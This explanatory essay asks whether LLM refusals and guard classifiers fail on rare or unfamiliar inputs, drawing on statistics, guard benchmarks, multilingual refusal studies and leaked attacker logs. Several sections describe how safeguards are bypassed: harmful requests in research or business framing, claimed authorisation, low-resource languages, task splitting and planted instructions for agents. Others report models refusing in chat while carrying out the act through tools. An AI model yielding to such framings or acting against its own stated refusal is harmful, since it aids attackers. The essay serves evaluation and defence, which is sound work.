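# Do content safety boundaries fail in the tails of the input distribution?

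## How safety filters are tuned and what their tails are

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write text that would help someone make a weapon or run a fraud. Their developers try to prevent this with a safety boundary, which separates the requests a system answers from those it blocks. The boundary comes partly from training the model to refuse some requests and partly from separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. Developers tune both mostly on typical requests, because those are the ones they have in quantity. How the boundary behaves on rare or unfamiliar requests is harder to know. This is an old problem in statistics, also faced by designers of sea walls and regulators of new drugs, who have to judge events that rarely appear in their records.

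*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an essay from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, traces the problem to the usual practice of training models to perform well on average. A type of request that makes up one in a million training examples contributes roughly a millionth of that average, so a model can handle it badly with little effect on its training score.

### Refusals and classifiers

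Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining certain requests. The tendency to refuse is then part of the same numerical weights that produce every other answer, and it has no separate setting for strictness. Anyone who wants a stricter model has to train it further or change its instructions.

Refusals also involve chance, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (which controls how random the word choice is). A single answer matched the majority result across all 20 for 92.5% of prompts, so a tester who asks once would misjudge about one prompt in thirteen. Asking three times raised the agreement to 95%.

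A classifier runs outside the main model. It reads the request, the answer or both and labels the text safe or unsafe, and the surrounding software acts on the label. Developers call the classifier a guard model when it is a separate model built for this job. An operator can replace or retune it without touching the main model, but running it adds computation to every exchange. The main example in the essay from the Alignment Research Center is a hypothetical detector that developers can use in training but that takes too much computation to run on every output afterwards.

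When an operator runs a filter on top of trained refusals, a harmful answer reaches the user only if both fail. If the two layers fail independently and each misses 1% of harmful requests, both will miss one in 10,000. But layers that developers built from similar examples may well miss the same requests, which would make the combined miss rate higher.

### From text to score to threshold

Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, set out how a typical guard model arrives at its verdict. The guard's reply starts with either "safe" or "unsafe". Before it emits that first token (a word or piece of a word), the network assigns each of the two candidates a raw number z, called a logit, and the software turns the pair into a probability:

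p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)]

For instance, logits of 2 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe" give a score of about 0.27. The operator chooses a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks the text if the score reaches τ. This text would pass at a τ of 0.5 but not at 0.25. *TWGuard* (2026) explains that Meta's Llama Guard also derives a score from the probability of its first token. The classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) instead have a final layer that outputs one number, which a sigmoid function maps to a score between 0 and 1.

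A filter can miss harmful content or raise a false alarm by blocking harmless content. *TRACE* (2026) gives the usual definitions of the two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of unsafe content that the guard labels safe, and the false positive rate is the share of safe content that it labels unsafe. For a given classifier, lowering τ can only reduce misses and add false alarms. The operator can choose the trade-off between the two errors, but improving that trade-off requires a better classifier.

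Most ordinary traffic is harmless, which favors tuning a filter for few false alarms. In a million requests of which 1,000 are harmful, a filter with a 1% false positive rate blocks 9,990 harmless requests, about ten for every harmful one it could catch. *TWGuard* reports that false alarms in its own deployment hurt users and raised maintenance costs, and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) notes that production guards run at a small false positive rate for this reason. A guard can perform well on average across all settings but poorly at such a strict one. In the second paper, 99.8% of the scores from the guard that reasons before answering were practically zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content it catches.

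The simplest way to pick τ is to leave it at 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found this a poor default. For two fine-tuned guards, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, the F1 score (which combines recall with the share of flagged items that are harmful) peaked at a threshold near 0.1. That threshold may not suit live traffic, because F1 depends on the share of harmful items, which is usually much larger in test sets.

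*Beyond Red-Teaming* compares two rules for setting a filter's threshold. One picks the threshold that maximises the share of harmful items caught plus the share of harmless items passed. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score that any known harmful example received, so the filter catches all of them. This guarantee covers only the known examples. If the next harmful text comes from the same source as n known ones, its chance of scoring below them all, and so being missed, is 1/(n + 1), ignoring ties. If it comes from a different source, that chance can't be calculated from the known examples.

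An operator can also calibrate on harmless text alone, setting τ so that only a chosen fraction q of safe examples scores above it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) works out the guarantee for this procedure, which it offers as a possible way to deploy a detector and did not use in its experiments. With m independent safe examples, the false alarm rate on new safe text from the same source is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

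q + √[ln(2/δ) / 2m].

For q = 1%, m = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the bound on the false-alarm rate is about 2.4%, which is cautious. The procedure gives no comparable bound on misses because, as the paper points out, controlling false alarms does not by itself limit the rate at which unsafe text gets through. The calculation uses no harmful text, so it contains no information about what scores harmful text receives.

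### Rare inputs, rare outputs and extreme scores

The tail of a distribution is the region far from its bulk, where observations are few. People in AI safety use the word for three different distributions, so the claim that safety boundaries "fail in the tails" can mean three different things.

The input tail consists of requests that are rare in the data developers used to train or tune the boundary, such as questions in a language with little text online or from a narrow scientific field. Most of these requests are harmless, so the boundary can fail there by blocking a legitimate question as easily as by answering a harmful one.

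The output tail consists of the rare answers a model can give to a single request, which may itself be ordinary. A model that usually refuses the request can still answer it on the ten-thousandth attempt. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of how rare an unsafe answer can be in a model with safety training, while testing typically samples about ten answers per prompt. The elicitation probability p is the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The chance that at least one of k independent samples shows it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at one in a million, ten samples have about a one in 100,000 chance of including an unsafe answer, so testers who try the prompt ten times will nearly always record it as safe.

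Finally, the tail of a harm score consists of the highest scores across all requests. The score could be, for example, the guard's score or the elicitation probability of the worst behaviour. Requests with extreme scores need not be unusual in wording or topic, and an oddly worded request may have a very low score. Score tails matter for predicting the worst case in a million requests from the worst case in a thousand.

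Whether safety boundaries fail in the tails therefore depends on which tail is meant. A filter might handle unfamiliar languages well while the model behind it still produces rare harmful outputs, and measurements of one do not transfer to the other.

### Inputs drawn at random and inputs chosen by a searcher

The answer also depends on who picks the inputs. Suppose one harmful request in a million gets past a boundary when users write without thinking about the filter. An operator can multiply that rate by the number of such requests to estimate how many failures to expect. But a person who wants a harmful answer rewrites the request after a refusal and tries again. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* uses this pattern to illustrate why successive attempts are not independent draws. The boundary's protection against such a person depends on how much effort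 it takes to find an input that gets through, and the failure rate in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to that effort.

Developers hire a red team to look for failures before release, then train the model on what the team finds. According to the Alignment Research Center, users can still trigger failures in two ways. They may happen upon inputs the red team never considered, or they may search deliberately with more resources than the red team had. The center's essay proposes treating the red team as a random process that produces inputs. In principle, one could then use the network's internals to estimate how likely this process is to produce a catastrophic input, even if it has never produced one.

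This approach allows probability theory to be applied to deliberately chosen inputs, but the resulting estimate covers only one team's methods, because an outsider with other methods would generate inputs through a different random process. The essay acknowledges this limit when it discusses distributional shift, the gap between the inputs in a test and those a system meets in use. It also reports that its estimation methods had not yet beaten simpler sampling techniques.

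### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a tester draws n harmful requests independently from some population and the filter stops every one. The true miss rate p may still be above zero. If it is p, a clean result has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. A thousand clean trials thus still allow three failures per thousand.

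Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credits the rule to the Canadian statistician Hanley and applies it to surgeons' reports of operations with no disasters. Depending on their size, published series of keyhole operations with no major blood vessel injuries were compatible with anything from 4 to 120 such injuries per 1,000 operations. Drug-safety staff use the same calculation for side effects that no trial participant suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement.

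If a filter fails on average once per million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of including a failure. A tester needs about three million queries without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million. At that rate, a service that handles ten million such queries a day would have about ten failures daily.

More refined statistics do not overcome the limits of a small test. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for estimating a rate from counts. When testers observe no harmful answers in n trials, the two-sided 95% interval runs from zero to about 3.7/n, so the data cannot show whether harmful answers are impossible or only rare.

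Clean tests can still be informative, as Kaur (2026) argues with the same arithmetic in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. For a harm that occurs once in 100 answers, 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the risk of wrongly certifying a model below 5%. AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful prompts, has more than enough. But a clean run through AdvBench barely helps distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate, because it is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. Even with a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of a given rate against half that rate once the higher of the two is below about 14 in a million.

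The 3/n bound assumes that the n trials are independent and come from the population that matters. A thousand rewordings of fifty requests may provide little more information than the original fifty. A bound calculated from typical harmful requests does not apply to requests in a rare language, or to those from someone determined to find a failure, because the tester never sampled from either group.

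Searching can also make a test much more informative. Kaur compares the chance q₁ that a red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe model with the chance q₀ that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With illustrative values of q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed campaign divides the odds by nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same if the unsafe model had a harm rate of one in 1,000 and the acceptable model one in 2,000. If the campaign is equally likely to succeed against both kinds of model, its failure provides no information about which kind is being tested, even if its success rate is high.

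### The breakdown point

All these calculations assume the data are correct. Real test sets contain wrong labels and stray entries, and attackers may plant some. The usual measure of an estimate's robustness to such errors is its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of outlying data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far off (Werner, 2024, *Robust Statistics meets elicitability*). *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 dissertation.

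The mean has the lowest possible breakdown point, 1/n, because replacing just one of n numbers with a large enough value can move the mean arbitrarily far. The median, the middle value of the sorted data, stays within the range of the good data until about half the numbers are bad. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the exact fraction as (n + 1)/2, rounded down, then divided by n. This means it takes three bad numbers out of five, or fifty out of a hundred, to move the median arbitrarily far.

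An error rate is an average of zeros and ones, so one wrong entry can shift it by at most 1/n. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, make the general point that bounded losses limit the damage outliers can do. This helps little when failures are rare. If the true miss rate is one in 1,000 and 1% of the labels are wrong, the label errors can outnumber the misses ten to one, which makes the estimate useless even though it stays bounded.

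A tester cannot simply switch to the median either, because the median harm score can be zero even when 49% of requests get harmful answers. Lecué and Lerasle distinguish outliers caused by corrupted data from those that are rare but important, such as frauds or tumours in medical images, and note that the two are often hard to tell apart. Failures of a safety boundary are important outliers, so a method that ignores extreme observations to limit the effect of corrupted data will ignore these failures too.

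Bad data can distort a model's evaluation as well as its fitting. In one simulation, Werner drew 5% of the errors in both the training and test data from a distribution with very heavy tails. A fitted model looked about as good as the true one when judged by mean squared error on the test data.

### Three families of extremes

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and the far ends of distributions. Bingham (2022), in *Tauberian Korevaar*, dates it to a 1928 paper by Fisher and Tippett. Its central theorem is the counterpart, for the largest value in a sample, of the central limit theorem for the average. It concerns the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution, suitably shifted and rescaled as n grows. The distribution of this rescaled maximum may not converge, but if it does, and the limit is not just a single point, the limit belongs to one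 of only three families.

The bounded family, named after Weibull, covers values with a ceiling, which the maximum approaches as the sample grows. The light-tailed family, named after Gumbel, covers tails that thin out roughly exponentially, including the normal distribution's. The heavy-tailed family, named after Fréchet, covers tails where the chance of exceeding a level falls only as a power of that level, so enormous values stay possible. The tail index is negative for bounded tails, zero for light ones and positive for heavy ones. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) uses it to measure how heavy a heavy tail is.

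When a sample grows from a thousand to a million, the typical maximum becomes about 32 times as large if the tail index is 0.5, but only doubles if the tail is exponential. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, it rises from about 0.999 to 0.999999. A forecast of rare failures from a small test therefore depends on which family the tail belongs to, whether the forecaster assumes a Gumbel tail or fits a Generalized Pareto distribution to the largest observations.

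Even choosing the correct family of distributions may not help much at realistic sample sizes. According to Bingham, Fisher and Tippett noticed that maxima of normal data approach their Gumbel limit extremely slowly. For numerical work, they preferred an intermediate approximation from another family.

The tail family also depends on the scale used for the score. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) states the standard result that the logarithm of a heavy-tailed quantity is light-tailed. Similarly, suppose the gap between a guard model's two logits, z_unsafe − z_safe, has an exponential tail, which puts it in the Gumbel family. Softmax turns this gap into a probability, which cannot exceed 1 and has a tail in the bounded family. The conversion doesn't change the ranking of the texts, so with a matching threshold the filter blocks exactly the same ones.

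## Guard models tested on newly written prompts

Researchers can look for failures on unfamiliar input by comparing a guard model's results on newly written prompts with its results on published ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) made this comparison for ten guard models with public weights. It used 1,300 published prompts and 145 written for the study. The published prompts were a mixture of harmful requests, ordinary conversation and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Each guard received every prompt once.

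Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate guard on the published prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. All ten guards were less accurate on the new prompts, by a median of about 34 points.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Loss (points) | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
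| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
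| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The last two columns are calculated from Young's totals. They are ranges because Young gives only one accuracy figure for the whole new set, including its ten harmless prompts. The tenth guard, a 7-billion-parameter community version of Llama Guard, lost about 31 points.

The 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way for the 145 new prompts, compared with less than 3 for the public set. Qwen3Guard's fall is about seven times the 8-point margin. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's 6.5-point loss is within the margin, so the data don't establish that this guard got worse. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because more than half of the new prompts came from two families (47 requests framed as research and 28 framed as business).

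### The mix of harmful and harmless prompts

Accuracy counts both harmless prompts passed and harmful prompts caught, and the share of harmless prompts differs greatly between Young's two sets. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that passed everything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of about 32 points that has nothing to do with unfamiliar input. The accuracy of the community version of Llama Guard, which caught only 4.5% of harmful prompts overall, fell by almost exactly that much.

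The share of harmful prompts caught is a fairer comparison. Llama-Guard-3-8B caught about a fifth of them in both sets. The guards that did well on the public prompts lost the most. Qwen3Guard still dropped from about 90% to about a third, and WildGuard and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B lost at least 30 percentage points each.

Llama-Guard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the new harmful prompts, more than most of the other models. But they also failed to pass about a third of the harmless prompts in the full test, so this is weak evidence that they recognise harm better. Some of their errors were replies with no usable label. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught 49.9% of all harmful prompts and passed 12.5%, which implies that more than a third of its replies to them had no usable label. It sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Whether such a reply lets a harmful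 prompt through depends on how the operator's software handles replies it can't parse.

### Unseen prompts and rare prompts

A prompt is unseen if it was not in the guard's training data. It is rare if few requests of its kind occur in some reference population, such as the training data or live traffic. Almost everything users type is unseen, even common requests. Well-known jailbreak texts are rare in ordinary traffic, but a guard's developers have probably collected hundreds of them. A request in a language with little training data can be both unseen and rare.

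Young's new prompts were unseen, but most of them looked ordinary. They used the language of research, business or security work, which is common in requests to workplace chatbots. Harmful requests in this language may be scarce among the harmful examples in a guard's training data, while harmless requests in the same language are plentiful. A guard trained on such data could learn to treat the style as a sign of safety. A harmful request in this style would then be in the tail of the harmful examples but in the middle of the harmless ones, so a stricter threshold would catch more of these requests only by blocking a lot of normal work.

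Young's error rates by type of prompt fit this account better than the idea that guards miss text because it looks strange. The ten guards' average error rate was 9–28% on the plainly worded categories of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and about 55% on published jailbreaks, which are often elaborate. On the new prompts, it reached 77% for research framing and 97% for business framing, although both framings read like ordinary professional text.

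### Contamination, shortcuts and disputed labels

Young suggests benchmark contamination as one possible reason for the drop, but concedes that the data can't prove it. If developers trained a guard on the public prompts, its score on those prompts partly measures memory. The guards got an average of 57% wrong on jailbreaks collected in 2022 and 2023, which had been public for years. This suggests that most of the guards had not memorised the answers, though Qwen3Guard, which scored much higher, could still have benefited from contamination.

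Young's new prompts changed the wording, the style and the explicitness of the harm together, so the study can't separate their effects. Isolating contamination would require new prompts in the old style, such as rewordings of JailbreakBench's blunt requests. If a guard still caught 90% of those, memorisation could not explain its score on the public prompts.

A more dramatic result in *GuardNet* (2026) has a similar problem. A public detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data, and an F1 of zero on 200 JailbreakBench prompts that *GuardNet* treats as unseen. But ProtectAI built the detector to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model processes. JailbreakBench tests something else, namely whether a system recognises harmful requests. The detector may have failed because it faced a different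 task. (Young's study counts the same benchmark as public and familiar.)

A classifier can also depend too heavily on public data without memorising prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models, using 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. He measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one. One classifier had an AUC of 0.996 in the usual test, on held-back prompts from the same datasets. When each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing, its AUC fell to 0.912. Across the four models, AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

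The classifiers had partly learned to tell where a prompt came from. A separate classifier, trained only to name the source dataset, was right 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising the source often revealed the label. Young's public set has the same weakness, because most of its harmful prompts came from jailbreak collections and its harmless ones from a collection of ordinary conversations. However, Fomin studied much simpler classifiers than Qwen3Guard, and their accuracy fell by at most about 25 points on any single dataset. Such shortcuts plausibly explain part of Qwen3Guard's drop, but probably not all of it.

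Some of the new prompts may also be harmless. One of Young's printed examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which any introductory security course would answer. Young's annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89, which shows that they applied the same standard, but other people might apply a different one. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new annotators labelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, and agreed with the original labels only 72.5% of the time. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces such disagreements to mistakes in following the task, unclear policies and real differences in values. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the guard developer Astroware AI, concludes that most of its guard's apparent misses on public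 benchmarks were labelling errors, though the company has an interest in that conclusion.

Disputed labels can't easily explain the whole drop. At least 60% of the 135 "harmful" labels would have to be wrong for Qwen3Guard's catch rate on the new prompts to match its 90% on the public ones. If a quarter were wrong, and the guard had let all the mislabeled prompts through, its catch rate would rise only to between 39% and 49%.

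Qwen3Guard therefore probably has a weakness on harmful requests in professional language, but 145 prompts from one study aren't enough to measure how large it is. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may lean towards styles expected to succeed, so the 33.8% is a poor estimate of how the guard would do on new harmful requests in general, let alone on rare ones.

### Harmless documents beside the request

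Showing a guard the same request twice, with only the text around it changed, avoids several of these problems. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) does this with retrieved documents. Many chatbots look up relevant texts and add them to the user's question before the model answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Harmless documents should not change whether the request is safe.

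The study used 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks. Five guards judged each query alone and then together with five passages from Wikipedia. Three of the guards were versions of Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models, prompted to act as guards. Adding the passages flipped the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% for the most stable guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. On average, 72% of the flips went from right to wrong, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. The researchers also had the guards check answers to the queries, with and without the documents. In this test, 8.4% of verdicts flipped, and 64% of a hand-labelled sample of 150 flips were for the worse.

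Adding one document to the query caused most of the flips, and adding more caused few others. Random documents also caused flips, fewer than relevant ones in three guards but more in the other two. All these variants used a standard template to join the documents to the query, so the template itself may cause part of the effect.

She and colleagues also tested 1,569 harmless queries from benchmarks designed to provoke false alarms, and the documents flipped about 14% of the verdicts. This time only a third of the flips were errors, and the rest corrected false alarms. Encyclopedic text apparently pushes a guard towards "safe" whatever the request is, much as a higher threshold would. If an operator calibrated the threshold on queries without documents, the guard would therefore miss more harmful requests than planned once documents were added.

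Simple remedies did little. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced flips in three of the five guards when they checked queries, but in four of the five it raised the share of flips that were errors. Giving the larger GPT-oss model more time to reason lowered its flip rate on queries by about half a percentage point. An operator could instead show the guard only the user's question, but then nothing would check the documents for planted instructions.

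Disputed labels can't cause a verdict to flip, because the request stays the same. Contamination could still play a part if a guard recognises a benchmark prompt on its own but not inside a longer text. The added material was certainly ordinary, since language models are trained on a great deal of Wikipedia and systems that retrieve documents are common. But the combination of a harmful request with pages of neutral prose was probably unfamiliar to the guards.

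### Guards and refusals in tool use

The format changes more when a model acts through software tools, for example by sending an email or transferring money. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, which Meta trained to classify harmful content, on two sets of agent tasks. The guard flagged 85% of the violations in a curated set but only 54% of the injected instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. Its false alarm rates on the two sets were 9% and 10%. Ray concludes that a guard trained on categories of harmful content transfers only partly to rules about what an agent may do.

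Both sets concern tool use, though, so the two figures do not measure the effect of moving from content to tools. The sets are also small. The curated set has 60 tool calls, including harmless ones. The 54% is 19 of 35 instructions, with a 95% interval from about 38% to 70%.

Llama Guard also saw only the text of each instruction, not where it came from, and in AgentDojo the source is what makes an instruction an attack. A request to send a message is fine if the user makes it but an attack if it was planted in a web page. Ray tested how much the source matters by giving general language models pairs of identical actions, one requested by the user and one by an untrusted document. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 and rated the two versions equally in the rest. Without the source,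 Llama Guard may have been unable to catch some of the attacks it missed, even if the format had been familiar.

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the format matters. The smallest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 85.2 (out of 100) on prompts from the WildGuard test set, but 9.8 on ATBench, a set of agent logs. Llama-Guard-3-8B scored 7.3 on the same logs. An F1 below 10 means recall or precision was below 10%. The small Qwen3Guard's confidence was also off by 49 points on average, so an operator could not have relied on its scores to set a threshold.

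The researchers then trained the small Qwen3Guard further on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, including conversations and agent logs. Its F1 on ATBench rose to 66.4, although the training data did not use ATBench's log format, and its results on ordinary prompts and answers barely changed. A guard can learn much of what it was missing from fairly little data, which suggests that it failed earlier because of a gap in its training, not because the cases were hopelessly ambiguous.

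Pham and colleagues call an input an "unseen view" if its format, policy or another feature of the setting differs from those in training. The definition does not mention frequency, so an unseen view can be common. Agent logs, for example, may be missing from a guard's training data yet make up most of what it judges after release. An operator can find such a gap by comparing the training data with a sample of real traffic.

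Trained refusals can also fail when models use tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through a tool call. This still happened in 219 cases when the system instructions stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat refusals with tool behaviour on 2,304 prompts and found that, in the worst cases, the gap reached 66% of the requests the model had refused in chat. The content of these requests was not unusual, since the models had identified them as harmful in chat.

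### What attackers' logs contain

All of these tests use prompts that researchers wrote or collected. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, instead examines records of real misuse. AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor log users' prompts on the machines where they run, and some attackers had accidentally exposed their logs online. Talos found no sophisticated encoding in these logs. Usually, the attackers claimed to have permission for what they were doing, and the model complied.

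This counts against the view that boundaries fail mainly on exotic input. A legitimate security tester would also claim to have permission, and Talos often could not tell testers from attackers. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios, for *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), that models are in a difficult position because they also have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. Better detection of strange text would not help much here, but proof of authorisation would, and in some of the logs the model asked for it.

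The logs are not enough to estimate how often safety boundaries miss harmful requests. That would require a count of all harmful requests, including those that models refused, which Talos had no way to get. A hundred successful attacks could come from 110 attempts or from 100,000. Talos also does not give the size of its collection, so even the 3/n rule can't put a limit on how common encoded prompts are among attackers. The logs came only from people careless enough to leave them exposed. Other methods may be more common among careful attackers and among people who attack through a chat website, which would not leave this kind of log on their machines.

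Even a refusal that appears in the logs can be hard to count. In one case Cisco Talos describes, a model refused, but the attacker switched to another model without safety training and still got the result. In another, a model began to object only after it had built most of the attack software. In a third, the operators had divided the work so finely that hardly any single request looked harmful. A per-request miss rate would describe that operation poorly, because most of the individual verdicts could be defended.

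A provider could estimate its miss rate by reviewing a random sample of the requests its filters let through. If one request in a thousand is harmful and the filters miss a tenth of those, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten misses. If an automated judge reviewed the sample, its mistakes could easily outnumber the real misses.

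## Refusals in languages that are rare in training data

Young's new prompts differed from the published ones in several ways at once, and nobody knows how rare such prompts are in a guard's training data. Comparing languages is a cleaner test of the input tail, because translating a request keeps its meaning roughly the same and testers can estimate how much text in each language a model saw in training. Developers rarely publish their training mixtures, so researchers often base these estimates on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

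In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed mismatched generalization as a reason to expect failures in rare languages. A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, from a huge and varied body of text, while safety training uses fewer and less varied examples. The model can therefore understand requests in forms that its safety training didn't cover, and it answers them like any other request. Wei and colleagues count translation into other languages among these forms.

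If this is right, the most dangerous languages may not be the rarest ones, because a model that barely knows a language can't give much help in it, harmful or otherwise. The worst case is a language that the model knows well but that its safety training hardly covered. As training data gets scarcer, refusals could keep falling while the number of usable harmful answers rises and then drops.

In the best-known early evidence, from 2023, harmful requests in low-resource languages (those with little digital text) got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites this result.

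### Refusal rates as data gets scarcer

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) compared refusals across 23 languages, which they sorted into three tiers by share of Common Crawl. They gave 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each language to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to judge whether each reply was a refusal.

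| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | 10, including English, Russian and Japanese | 87.9% |
| Medium-resource | 0.1–1% | 7, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean | 78.9% |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba | 43.9% |

In the low-resource languages the models refused 9.8% of harmless prompts on average, so they still treated harmful and harmless requests differently.

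The refusal rate falls nine percentage points at the first step down in resource tier and 35 at the second. It also varies widely by model. In the low-resource tier, Google's Gemma 2 refused 70.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 32.5% for Llama 3.1 and 28.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

There is little evidence for ranking the languages within the lowest tier by refusal rate. *LSR* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, and links the decline to how much text each language has online. But the test had only 14 prompts per language, so the 95% intervals are wide, running from roughly 33% to 79% for Yoruba and from 16% to 61% for Igala. The drop from English is real, but the order of the four African languages could easily be due to chance.

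The pattern is less regular among languages with more data. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test led by Singapore's AI safety institute with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Native speakers checked the more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, and human verdicts overrode those of an automated judge.

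On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and every language stayed within about 10–15% of English. Kiswahili lagged behind English, but so did Mandarin and Japanese. On jailbreak prompts, at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English did worse than other languages and trailed the best of them by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. "Acceptable" covers both safety and relevance, so these figures don't separate misses from false alarms.

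Refusals partly carry over from one language to another, so the amount of refusal training in a language doesn't alone determine how well a model refuses in it. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes eleven versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with refusal training in a single language. Training in English alone gave the lowest attack success rates across languages. Training in Latvian or Lithuanian gave the highest, and models trained in other languages tended to be most vulnerable to attacks in those two languages. Results were similar within closely related pairs such as Polish and Czech. A language may therefore need few refusal examples of its own if the model connects it well to a language that has them.

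### Harm scores that fall short of refusal

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, its internal activations may contain no sign of the harm, or they may contain a sign that doesn't trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues tested which explanation was correct. For each model, they used the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts in the high-resource languages as a "harmfulness direction". A prompt's harm score is its position along this direction.

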